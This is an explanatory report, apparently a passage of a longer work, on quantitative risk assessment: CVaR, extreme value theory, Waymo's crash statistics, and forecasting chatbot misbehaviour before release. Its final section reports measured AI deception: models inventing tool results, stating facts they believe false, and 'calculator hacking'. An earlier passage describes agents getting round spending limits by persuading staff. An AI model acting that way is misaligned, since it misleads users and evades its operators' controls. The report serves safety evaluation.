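| €500,000 | Almost certain | 1 in 1,000 |
| €1.2 million | About 1 in 44 | 1 in 1,000 |
| €1.5 million | About 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
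| €100 million | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

The area under the curve equals the expected harm:

E[H] = ∫₀^∞ P(H > x) dx

The second plant's curve is a rectangle 0.001 high and €1 billion wide, so its area is €1 million. The first plant's curve has the same area but is close to 1 high and about €1 million wide. A regulator can tell the plants apart by limiting the curve's height at several points. For example, Britain limits the annual chance of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site to 1 in 5,000.

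Limits of this kind go back to F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety expert who in 1967 drew a line on a graph of accident frequency against the amount of radioactive iodine-131 released. Griesmeyer and Okrent report in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria* that the line had a slope of −1.5 on logarithmic scales, so a release ten times larger had to be about 32 times rarer. Wellock (2021) explains in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that Farmer made the line steeper for large accidents because he believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones.

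Engineers have disagreed about what the line limits. If it applies to each possible accident separately, a reactor with 100 kinds of accident, all just below the line, could have nearly 100 times the risk of one such accident. Beninson and Lindell think the line makes sense for a whole reactor only as a limit on the exceedance curve. Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986) argue that the line is a probability density, which gives the probability per unit of release.

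The slope of the line also affects whether the expected harm is finite. Later British papers redrew the line with a slope of −1. As an exceedance curve, that is P(H > x) = a/x for some constant a, so the area under it between x and 10x is about 2.3a however large x is. The total area, which equals the expected harm, is therefore infinite unless something limits the release. With a slope of −1.5, each tenfold range adds about a third as much as the one before, so the total is finite.

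### Conditional value at risk

Regulators may also want a single number that reflects the worst outcomes. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit money to cover the harm the robot might do. A deposit equal to the expected harm would be far too small to cover a disaster. Planning for the worst case is often too cautious, since a car that had to rule out every crash could not be driven at all.

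Two measures lie between these extremes. The value at risk at 1% is the smallest amount that harm exceeds in at most 1% of years. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 1% is the average harm in the worst 1% of years.

The worst 1% of 1,000 years at the second plant is ten years, and on average one of them contains the explosion. The CVaR is therefore €1 billion divided by ten, or €100 million.

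| | Plant with minor accidents | Plant that may explode |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | €1 million | €1 million |
| Value at risk, 1% | €1.24 million | €0 |
| CVaR, worst 10% of years | €1.18 million | €10 million |
| CVaR, worst 1% | €1.28 million | €100 million |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | €1.35 million | €1 billion |

The value at risk makes the second plant look harmless, because an explosion happens in fewer than 1% of years. The value at risk would still be zero if the explosion cost €10 billion.

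Value at risk can also mislead a company that adds up its risks. If a company owns twenty plants like the second one, each plant has a value at risk of zero, but the chance of at least one explosion in a year is about 2%, so the company's value at risk is €1 billion. The CVaR of a group is never more than the sum of its members' CVaRs. Here the company's CVaR is about €1.02 billion, while the sum for the twenty plants is €2 billion. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) gives this property as the reason that CVaR counts as a "coherent" risk measure and value at risk does not. Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, replaced value at risk with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk.

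CVaR is hard to estimate from past records. Ten years of records from the second plant, for example, would most likely show no harm. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends conformal prediction to control CVaR directly, but it still requires that past and future cases come from the same source and that the loss change in only one direction as the engineers adjust the system's setting. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) tries to relax the first condition by adjusting the setting as results come in. Its experiments include a language model whose outputs gradually become more toxic.

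### Extrapolating to larger losses

Engineers who have records of moderate losses can try to estimate the probability of larger ones with extreme value theory. For many distributions, losses above a high enough threshold u approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > x | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, x − u. The shape ξ determines how quickly very large losses become rare:

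- If ξ is negative, losses cannot exceed u + σ/|ξ|.
- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ), so the probability falls by the same factor with every extra euro.
- If ξ is positive, the probability eventually falls only as a power of x. On logarithmic scales, the curve approaches a straight line with slope −1/ξ.

The average excess is the area under this curve, which is σ/(1 − ξ) when ξ is below 1. When ξ equals 1, the chance that the excess is more than y is σ/(σ + y), and the area up to y is σ ln(1 + y/σ). This area grows without limit as y increases, so the mean is infinite, as it was for the line with slope −1. The mean is also infinite for larger ξ, because the curve falls even more slowly.

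The loss from any real accident is finite, so when the fitted curve has an infinite mean, the expected harm depends on the largest loss that is physically possible. The average of past losses is then a poor guide, because one new loss could exceed all the earlier ones combined.

Suppose an insurer has records of 50 accidents that cost more than €1 million each, and σ is €1 million. The forecast for larger accidents depends heavily on ξ:

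| ξ | Share above €3 million | Share above €10 million | Share above €100 million | Average excess over €1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19% | 0.6% | 1 in 3.9 million | €1.25 million |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.3% | 1 in 2,550 | €2 million |
| 0.8 | 30% | 7.2% | 1 in 240 | €5 million |
| 1.0 | 33% | 10% | 1 in 100 | Infinite |

Fifty accidents are hardly enough to tell these rows apart. The insurer would expect about 9 of the 50 to cost more than €3 million if ξ = 0.2, and about 15 if ξ = 0.8. If the best estimate of ξ is 0.5, its standard error is roughly (1 + ξ)/√50, or 0.21, so both 0.2 and 0.8 are plausible. Yet the predicted share of accidents above €100 million is about 16,000 times larger with ξ = 0.8 than with ξ = 0.2.

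The method also assumes that large losses arise in much the same way as moderate ones. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) describes this assumption as smoothness, meaning that the process must behave regularly enough for a trend in the observed range to continue beyond it. If a plant's minor accidents are slips and spills, data on them may not help estimate the chance of an explosion, however many are recorded, because explosions can have different causes.

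### From near misses to crashes

Traffic researchers use the same formula to estimate how often crashes happen. They measure the time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction. This time is short in a near miss and zero in a crash. They reverse its sign so that more dangerous encounters have higher values, then fit the distribution to the near misses.

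For example, suppose they count every encounter below 1.5 seconds as a near miss and find that σ is 0.3 seconds. About 1 near miss in 150 ends in a crash if ξ is 0, and about 1 in 1,000 if ξ is −0.1. If ξ is −0.2, the formula implies that crashes never happen.

In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) tested the approach on five Leeds junctions with traffic lights. They simulated an hour of traffic at each junction five times with two models of driver behaviour: a standard set of rules with default settings, and a machine-learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. They extrapolated from the simulated near misses to a yearly number of crashes, then compared it with police records for 2021 to 2023.

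The machine-learning model's predictions were consistent with the records. The rule-based model gave no meaningful predictions, presumably because nobody had calibrated it to these junctions. Counting the crashes that the machine-learning model itself produced also gave poor predictions. The researchers had expected this, since recordings of real traffic contain many near misses but hardly any crashes for a model to learn from.

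This is encouraging, but police records for five junctions are a weak check. If a junction had six crashes in three years, for example, the 95% confidence interval for its crash rate runs from 0.7 to 4.4 a year, so quite different predictions could all agree with the records.

Other researchers apply the method to near misses on real roads. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how Anis and colleagues used sensor data from automated vehicles to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

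A predicted number of crashes does not measure their severity. Vaicenavicius and colleagues suggest using published evidence on injuries to model the harm from a collision as a function of impact speed.

### Limiting severity by design

Engineers can also restrict what a system is able to do, so that even its worst failure causes limited harm. Halving the braking car's speed to 10 metres per second reduces its energy in a collision to a quarter and shortens its stopping distance from 30 metres to 7.5. A weak motor limits how hard a robot arm can push, whatever commands its software sends.

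For an AI agent, the equivalent is to limit its permissions and its money. If no failure can cost more than M, and the probability of failure per task is at most p, then

expected harm per task ≤ p × M

Suppose a company tests an AI agent that orders supplies, and it completes 3,000 tasks without a failure. This gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.001 on its failure rate. If the agent's payment card allows at most €500 per task, the expected loss is at most €0.50 per task at that bound. Without a spending limit, the same test would put no bound on the expected loss, because a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks could cost any amount. The company also needs a limit on total spending. If 10,000 copies of the agent share a fault and fail on the same day, they could lose €5 million while each stays within its own limit.

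Making actions reversible limits the harm to what happens before someone notices the failure. If an agent changes 100 records an hour, and a person checks them every eight hours, the company may have to restore 800 records from a backup. But a backup cannot undo a decision someone has already based on a wrong record, or recall confidential data the agent has sent to a stranger.

Shutting a system down limits the severity of a failure only if stopping is safe and the shutdown works. Wellock recounts a dispute that began in 1969 over the emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the US regulator's advisory committee, estimated that the shutdown would fail about once in 1,000 demands, partly because a single defect can disable several redundant parts. Such a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany. General Electric estimated about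 one failure in 400 trillion demands.

### When a limit holds and when it fails

A limit on severity is firmer than a statistical estimate when the limit comes from physics or from a mechanism that the AI system cannot influence. Such a limit holds even for untested inputs and when the operational profile changes. For example, Beninson and Lindell point out that a reactor cannot release more iodine than its core, stored fuel, waste and filters contain.

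An upper limit on severity can still be too high to be reassuring. According to Wellock, a 1957 US government study estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. When researchers updated the study in the mid-1960s, the estimates were worse because newer reactors were larger and contained more radioactive material.

The second limit was the containment building around the reactor. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that engineers had counted on it to hold in every case, so that even the worst accident would harm nobody outside. In 1966 experts realised that the molten core of a large reactor might melt through its vessel and breach the building. The accident that the building was meant to contain could therefore destroy it, and from then on, Weinberg said, they had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very improbable.

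Even when a limit on an AI system holds, the system can cause harm beyond that limit through people or machines that the limit does not cover. An agent with a €500 card might persuade an employee to approve a €500,000 transfer, or write a program that someone else runs with wider permissions. A robot arm too weak to injure anyone could push the button that starts a heavy press.

Engineers therefore have to trace what each output can cause and add limits there too, for example by having the bank confirm large transfers with a second employee. If the remaining chance of getting round the limits is q per year, and the harm could then reach €100 million, this adds at most q × €100 million a year to the expected harm, or €10,000 if q is 1 in 10,000. But q is also a failure probability, so engineers need evidence for it, and it may be as hard to measure as the original failure probability.

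Chatbots are especially hard to limit in this way. A chatbot without other tools can only produce text, so most of the serious harm it could cause depends on what people do after reading that text. Limiting the length of answers or the number per day does little to restrict that harm, because one short answer could be enough to cause it.

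## What has the road record of driverless cars shown?

Driverless taxis provide the largest record of how often an AI system controlling a physical machine fails in everyday use. Almost all the data needed to calculate a failure rate come from Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020. US companies must report crashes to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, but not how far their cars drive. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files crash reports, but without mileage it can compare only the mix of crash types, not how often they happen.

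### The figures to June 2026

The *Waymo Safety Impact* page, which Waymo updates every few months, reports 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. About 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The company compares the number of crashes its cars had, whoever was at fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

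| Result of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The approximate counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are based on the Poisson distribution, with the human crash rate taken as exactly known. This is a fair approximation because people drive billions of miles in these cities, so nearly all the random error comes from Waymo's much smaller crash count. The interval for serious crashes is the widest because it is based on only three events.

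These intervals allow for luck, but not for mistakes in the human benchmark.

### Adjusting the human benchmark

To set a human benchmark, Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate. They count only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles so far. The benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a national average would be misleading in both.

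Crash rates also vary within a city, and taxis drive mostly where their customers are. The researchers therefore weight the human crash rate in each area by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and six in the centre, and do three quarters of their driving in the suburbs, so that their average is three. If the taxis do three quarters of their driving in the centre, their crash rate should be compared with a human rate of 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 6 = 5 per million miles.

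NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, whereas Waymo has to report every injury crash it knows of. Waymo corrects the benchmark for this, in effect by dividing the police figure by 0.68. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the other two rows of the table because it has no estimate of how many such crashes go unreported.

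The two rates must also use the same unit. If two cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that also crashes once in 100 miles would look twice as dangerous as these cars if its rate were compared with one crash per 200 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles in both rates.

The comparison with human drivers is still imperfect. The mileage data are annual averages, so the researchers cannot adjust for higher crash rates late at night. None of the five cities gets much snow. The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Britain's legal standard of a "careful and competent" driver is stricter. Waymo acknowledges that nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for unimpaired drivers.

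*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment.

### Independent checks and criticism

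*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the newest peer-reviewed comparison. It covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of Waymo's current total, and Waymo still uses its methods. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In the figures to June 2026, Waymo had 15 such crashes with injuries, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had.

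Waymo has improved much less on rear-end crashes. It had 88 with injuries, compared with an expected 169. Other drivers probably caused most of them, because the IIHS study found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. The figures don't show how many of these crashes happened because a Waymo braked unnecessarily.

Waymo has an interest in the results of its own studies, but it says that the methods have passed peer review and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. The IIHS study is stronger evidence because outside researchers decided which crashes to count. They examined 736 crashes on public roads from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the reportable crashes over about 50 million miles. That rate is 68% below the human rate, with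 a 95% interval of roughly 59% to 75% if we again treat the human rate as known. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

The study's results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect the difficulty of judging which crashes people would report. The study still relies on Waymo for its mileage data.

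Streetsblog mainly objects that human drivers are a poor standard, since public transport is far safer than both human-driven and driverless cars. It also points out that crash counts leave out other dangers, such as Waymo's cars illegally passing school buses or blocking emergency vehicles. Blocking an ambulance can cause a death without a crash. The overall crash rate can also hide a failure that people would find unacceptable. When a Waymo hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica early in 2026, it counted as one crash among many, no matter how preventable it was.

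Another criticism is that robotaxis add traffic by driving around empty. Waymo answers that total mileage would have to rise by over 80% to cancel out an 80% reduction in crashes. This understates Waymo's case, because cars with a fifth of the human crash rate could drive five times as many miles as the people they replace before they had as many crashes.

### What the data can show about deaths

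*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US death rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At that rate, human drivers would cause between 3.0 and 3.8 deaths over 271.3 million miles. This estimate is rough because the national rate includes freeways and country roads.

So few deaths are expected that even a record with none would only just be convincing, because a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have a 2% to 5% chance of causing none. A single fatal crash would raise the 95% upper confidence bound to 4.7/271.3 million, or 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately from serious injuries, and says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

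Showing that Waymo has a lower death rate than human drivers may not take much longer. Suppose the human rate is 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles and Waymo's true rate is 80% lower. A test that allows up to two fatal crashes in 525 million miles would then have about an 87% chance of showing that Waymo is safer. Waymo added 51 million miles between March and June 2026, so at that pace it would reach 525 million in about 15 months. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 11 billion miles was for a fleet only 20% safer than human drivers.

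Until then, the evidence on deaths is indirect. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that it would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause, but reconstructing their crashes can't reveal harm that only a driverless car would cause. In 2023, for example, a driverless car from Cruise, then a General Motors company, dragged a woman 20 feet after a human driver had knocked her down.

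### Expanding a fleet in stages

Developers had to decide whether to put driverless cars on the road long before any of these figures existed. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a more modest claim for this stage. The developer claims that the fleet will probably have no accident over a limited amount of future driving, rather than that its accident rate is permanently very low. If the fleet then has no accident, that record justifies a larger amount of driving.

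The calculation is a form of conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor first states a probability, P, that the system has no dangerous faults. Suppose it then completes T trips without an accident, and the developer wants to allow another k × T. If the system does have a fault, let x be the chance that the fault would stay hidden for the first T trips. The chance of its staying hidden throughout is x^(k+1), so by Bayes' theorem

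P(no accident in the next kT trips) = [P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P)x]

Nobody knows x, so the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest answer. With P = 0.9 and k = 5, that value is about 0.69. A more frequent fault would probably have appeared already, and a rarer one would probably stay hidden for longer. The answer is then 0.94, so if a fixed fleet of driverless trucks works in a mine for a year without an accident, it has at least a 94% chance of working for five more years without one.

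Most of that confidence was already in the prior, before any evidence was counted. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that their method "does not create evidence out of thin air". Under the uniform prior that Littlewood and Strigini used, the chance of five more clean years would be only one in six.

They also work through an example for cars on public roads, where nobody could claim that the software has no faults. The assessor is instead 80% confident that the car has at most one accident per 100 million km, and requires a 90% chance of no accident at each stage. This allows the developer to drive three times as far as the cars have already driven:

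1. In the first month, one test car drives 10,000 km without an accident.
2. In the second month, three cars drive the same distance each. The total is now four car-months.
3. In the third month, the developer could run up to 12 cars but runs nine. The total is now 13 car-months.
4. The clean record now supports another 39 car-months, or about 4.3 months with nine cars.

The example treats a rate of one accident per 100 million km as zero. This is reasonable for the first 100 car-months, which cover a million km and so add at most a 1% chance of an accident, but the approximation gets worse as the fleet grows.

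A growing fleet also uses up the permitted driving faster. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of time. After t years, driving k times that distance again takes only (√(k + 1) − 1) × t more years. With k = 5, one clean year supports about 1.45 more years instead of five. If the factory suddenly increases production, the period becomes even shorter, and the developer may have to wait before expanding further.

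The method works best for small fleets in controlled places and for the first months of a larger fleet. A single accident wipes out all the confidence built up so far. Bishop and colleagues think this is right for an early accident, which would be a strong warning, but any large fleet will eventually have accidents, even if it is very safe. Waymo has had 183 injury crashes, so it can estimate its injury crash rate directly instead of using this method.

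### Looking at the results more than once

Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes after 170 million miles, 94% fewer after 221 million and 95% fewer after 271 million. Repeated checks raise the chance of a false result here, as they did when the engineers kept extending the braking test. If a fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers and an analyst tests for a difference at regular intervals, the chance of wrongly finding one at least once is 5% with a single check, about 14% with five and 25% with twenty, and it approaches 100% as the number of checks grows without limit.

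A sequential test avoids this problem. It can use the same betting argument as the run-time monitor described earlier, with the analyst betting that the fleet has 80% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. If h is the human rate, one unit of imaginary money becomes, after m miles and x fatal crashes,

0.2ˣ × e^(0.8hm)

Each crash cuts the money to a fifth, and every mile without one increases it slightly. By Ville's inequality, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if the fleet is no safer than human drivers. The analyst can therefore check after every mile and declare the fleet safer as soon as the money reaches 20. With h at 1.2 per 100 million miles, this takes the following distances:

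| Fatal crashes so far | Length fixed in advance | Sequential test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million miles | 312 million miles |
| 1 | 395 million | 480 million |
| 2 | 525 million | 647 million |

A test that allows checking at any time needs about a quarter more driving. For serious crashes, the choice of test hardly matters. Waymo had three in 271 million miles, where human drivers would have had 58, so the money in the betting test would have reached about 10¹⁸. Repeated checking therefore cannot explain Waymo's result.

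### After a software update

Waymo's totals combine every version of its software and hardware, and many of the cars they cover no longer exist in that form. The company replies that separating the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group, and that recent miles make up most of the total.

The difference between the March and June 2026 editions of Waymo's page implies about 27 injury crashes in the latest 51 million miles, or 0.53 per million. The 95% interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.78, well below the human benchmark of 3.77. The fleet is now large enough that a single quarter can show that recent versions have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but not that they are better than earlier versions, which had 0.71 per million. The number of serious crashes did not change between the two editions, although human drivers would have had about eight more over the same distance.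 That count could rise, because Waymo leaves out cases for which it is still waiting for the police report.

None of this is available on the day an update goes out. As in Zhao and colleagues' example, how much of the old evidence the developer can still use depends on how sure they are that the new version is no worse.

The developer can also watch for deterioration by using a sequential test to bet on a higher crash rate. Waymo drives about 4 million miles a week. At that pace, if an update doubled the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 per million miles, the money in the test would typically reach the detection threshold of 20 in about three weeks. If the update doubled only the rate of serious crashes, detecting it would take more than three years.

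### In a new city

Waymo's first few million miles in Atlanta are, on their own, weak evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its cars had no serious crashes there, while human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 30% chance of having no serious crashes. By June the expected number had risen to about 1.9, which still leaves a 15% chance. Waymo's table lists the absence of serious crashes as a 100% reduction.

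Injury crashes are more informative. Waymo had about seven in Atlanta by June, compared with about 56 expected for human drivers. Its injury crash rate is fairly similar across the five cities, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. This gives some reason to expect a similar rate in a sixth city with similar roads and weather. The percentage reduction is harder to predict because it also depends on the human crash rate there. The five cities provide very little evidence about snow or freeways, and the bounds discussed earlier for a change of conditions would be too loose to help.

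### What regulators ask for

The main American rules on this evidence require companies to report crashes. Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report crashes. Since 2021, NHTSA has required reports from companies nationwide under its Standing General Order, which it designed mainly to find defects and enforce recalls. Neither rule sets a maximum crash rate or requires companies to show that their cars are safer than human drivers.

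In June 2025, NHTSA changed its crash-reporting order so that companies no longer have to report some very minor incidents. This brought the reporting threshold closer to the one for human drivers, but crash counts from before and after the change are not directly comparable. Researchers need crash locations to build a fair benchmark, but the new form left out the postcode until NHTSA restored it that September.

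The largest gap in the federal crash reports is mileage. If another company released a fleet that crashed twice as often as human drivers, the reports would show the number of crashes but not the rate. IIHS's president, David Harkey, accepts that driverless cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but he does not think the present system is good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Waymo decides whether new software is safe enough to release using a safety case based on simulation, track tests and other evidence. It uses crash statistics only after release, to check whether that process works.

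## Can a language model's rate of misbehaviour be predicted before release?

Waymo's crash statistics describe software already on the road. A company replacing one chatbot model with another would like to know the new model's failure rate before anyone uses it. The company can test the new model on saved records of real conversations, which gives it an advantage over a carmaker.

### Why scores on hard prompts are not failure rates

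Developers usually test a new model on prompts chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI takes many of its test prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that family of models, cautions that error rates on these prompts are "not representative of average production traffic".

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report both kinds of figure for GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model:

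| Type of violation | Failures on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in ordinary use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,200 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

The ratios vary too much for a single conversion factor to work. Choosing hard prompts resembles importance sampling, but nobody knows how often each kind of prompt arises in use, so the developers can't reweight the failures.

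Failure rates on hard prompts can move in the opposite direction from failure rates in ordinary use. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, failures on hard prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in ordinary use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, use a method called deployment simulation:

1. They pick random user messages from conversations with an earlier model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, which they call the prefix, and discard the rest.
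2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. A grader labels each reply for every tracked category. The share of replies it flags is the forecast, which the researchers then freeze along with the grader's instructions.
5. After the release, the same grader labels real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

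Because the prefixes are a random sample of real use, the share of failures estimates Σ P(i) × f(i) without weights. But the simulation covers only one reply. In real use, the new model would also have written the earlier replies, and the user might have responded differently. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The data come from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, in the "Thinking" versions that reason before they answer. The 20 categories include forbidden content, such as hate, and deceptive behaviour, such as inventing search results.

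The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out temporary chats, OpenAI's employees, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, other companies' software that calls the models, the coding agent Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. The measured rates may not apply to this excluded traffic. For example, if it were half of all use and had ten times the failure rate, the overall rate would be 5.5 times the measured one.

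### How accurate were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues first checked whether the simulation could predict which types of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They could compare it with the hard prompts in nine categories over three releases. In 13 of these 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the hard prompts did so in seven (54%).

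The two methods gave different results in five of the 13 cases. In three of those, the hard prompts yielded no prediction because every model had a perfect score on extremism. This is a weakness of such tests, but five cases are not many. Over all 27 cases, including the small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. Over 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. Some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so a forecast can achieve a high correlation without predicting how rates change between models. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that every rate stays the same as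 in GPT-5.2.

These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Rate in GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate in GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting facts it believes are false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

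In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted that this would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

The data did not support the preregistered hypothesis that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change (p = 0.66). Each forecast was scored on the probability it had assigned to the actual number of failures, so common behaviours counted most. The simulation's success with tool results and its failure with false facts nearly cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

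The simulation outperformed the other method in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed less. That is useful if the aim is to detect changes. But developers don't know before release which rates will change, so they can't choose the better method for each category.

The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates, they registered the new forecasts used in the published results. The March forecasts, the only ones completed before release, did not clearly beat either the assumption of no change (p = 0.64) or the rates inferred from hard prompts (p = 0.13). The April forecasts did beat the rates inferred from hard prompts, but the researchers then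 found and corrected errors in the comparison data. The final p-value is 0.047, and they do not treat it as confirmation.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulated environment differs from the real service. After the release, the researchers could separate these causes by running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations as well as on those from GPT-5.2:

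forecast / actual rate = (rate on old prefixes / rate on new prefixes) × (rate on new prefixes / actual rate)

Both rates in the first bracket come from the simulator, so that bracket measures the effect of the different conversations. The second bracket compares simulated and real replies to the same kind of conversation, so it measures the effect of the environment. The errors partly cancel if one is too high and the other is too low.

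For the worst forecasts, the environment mattered more. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8 to the error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since corrected.

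Differences between old and new conversations may matter more when a model can do something new, because the old records contain no requests for abilities that the earlier model lacked. The researchers do not claim that their results apply to such a change. Even for the same model, the rate of misbehaviour varies from week to week, often by more than it changes between one model and the next. Using only the most recent conversations might therefore improve the forecasts, but OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, which complicates the comparison.

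### Finding misbehaviour nobody was looking for

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran their audit on a simulation of that release and found the behaviour, so they could have discovered it before release. This is encouraging, but it is a single example of a fairly common behaviour.

For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers assume that the audit detects any behaviour that appears at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear 20 times on average and have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would be at most about 5%. This gives 95% confidence that the audit missed no behaviour more common than this, provided the assumption about detection is correct.

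Much rarer failures will usually not appear at all. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated conversations, so estimating its rate requires other methods.

### Simulating tools

An AI agent may use its tools hundreds of times in one task, for example to edit files or send network requests. Testing an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so the researchers have another language model invent the result of each action.

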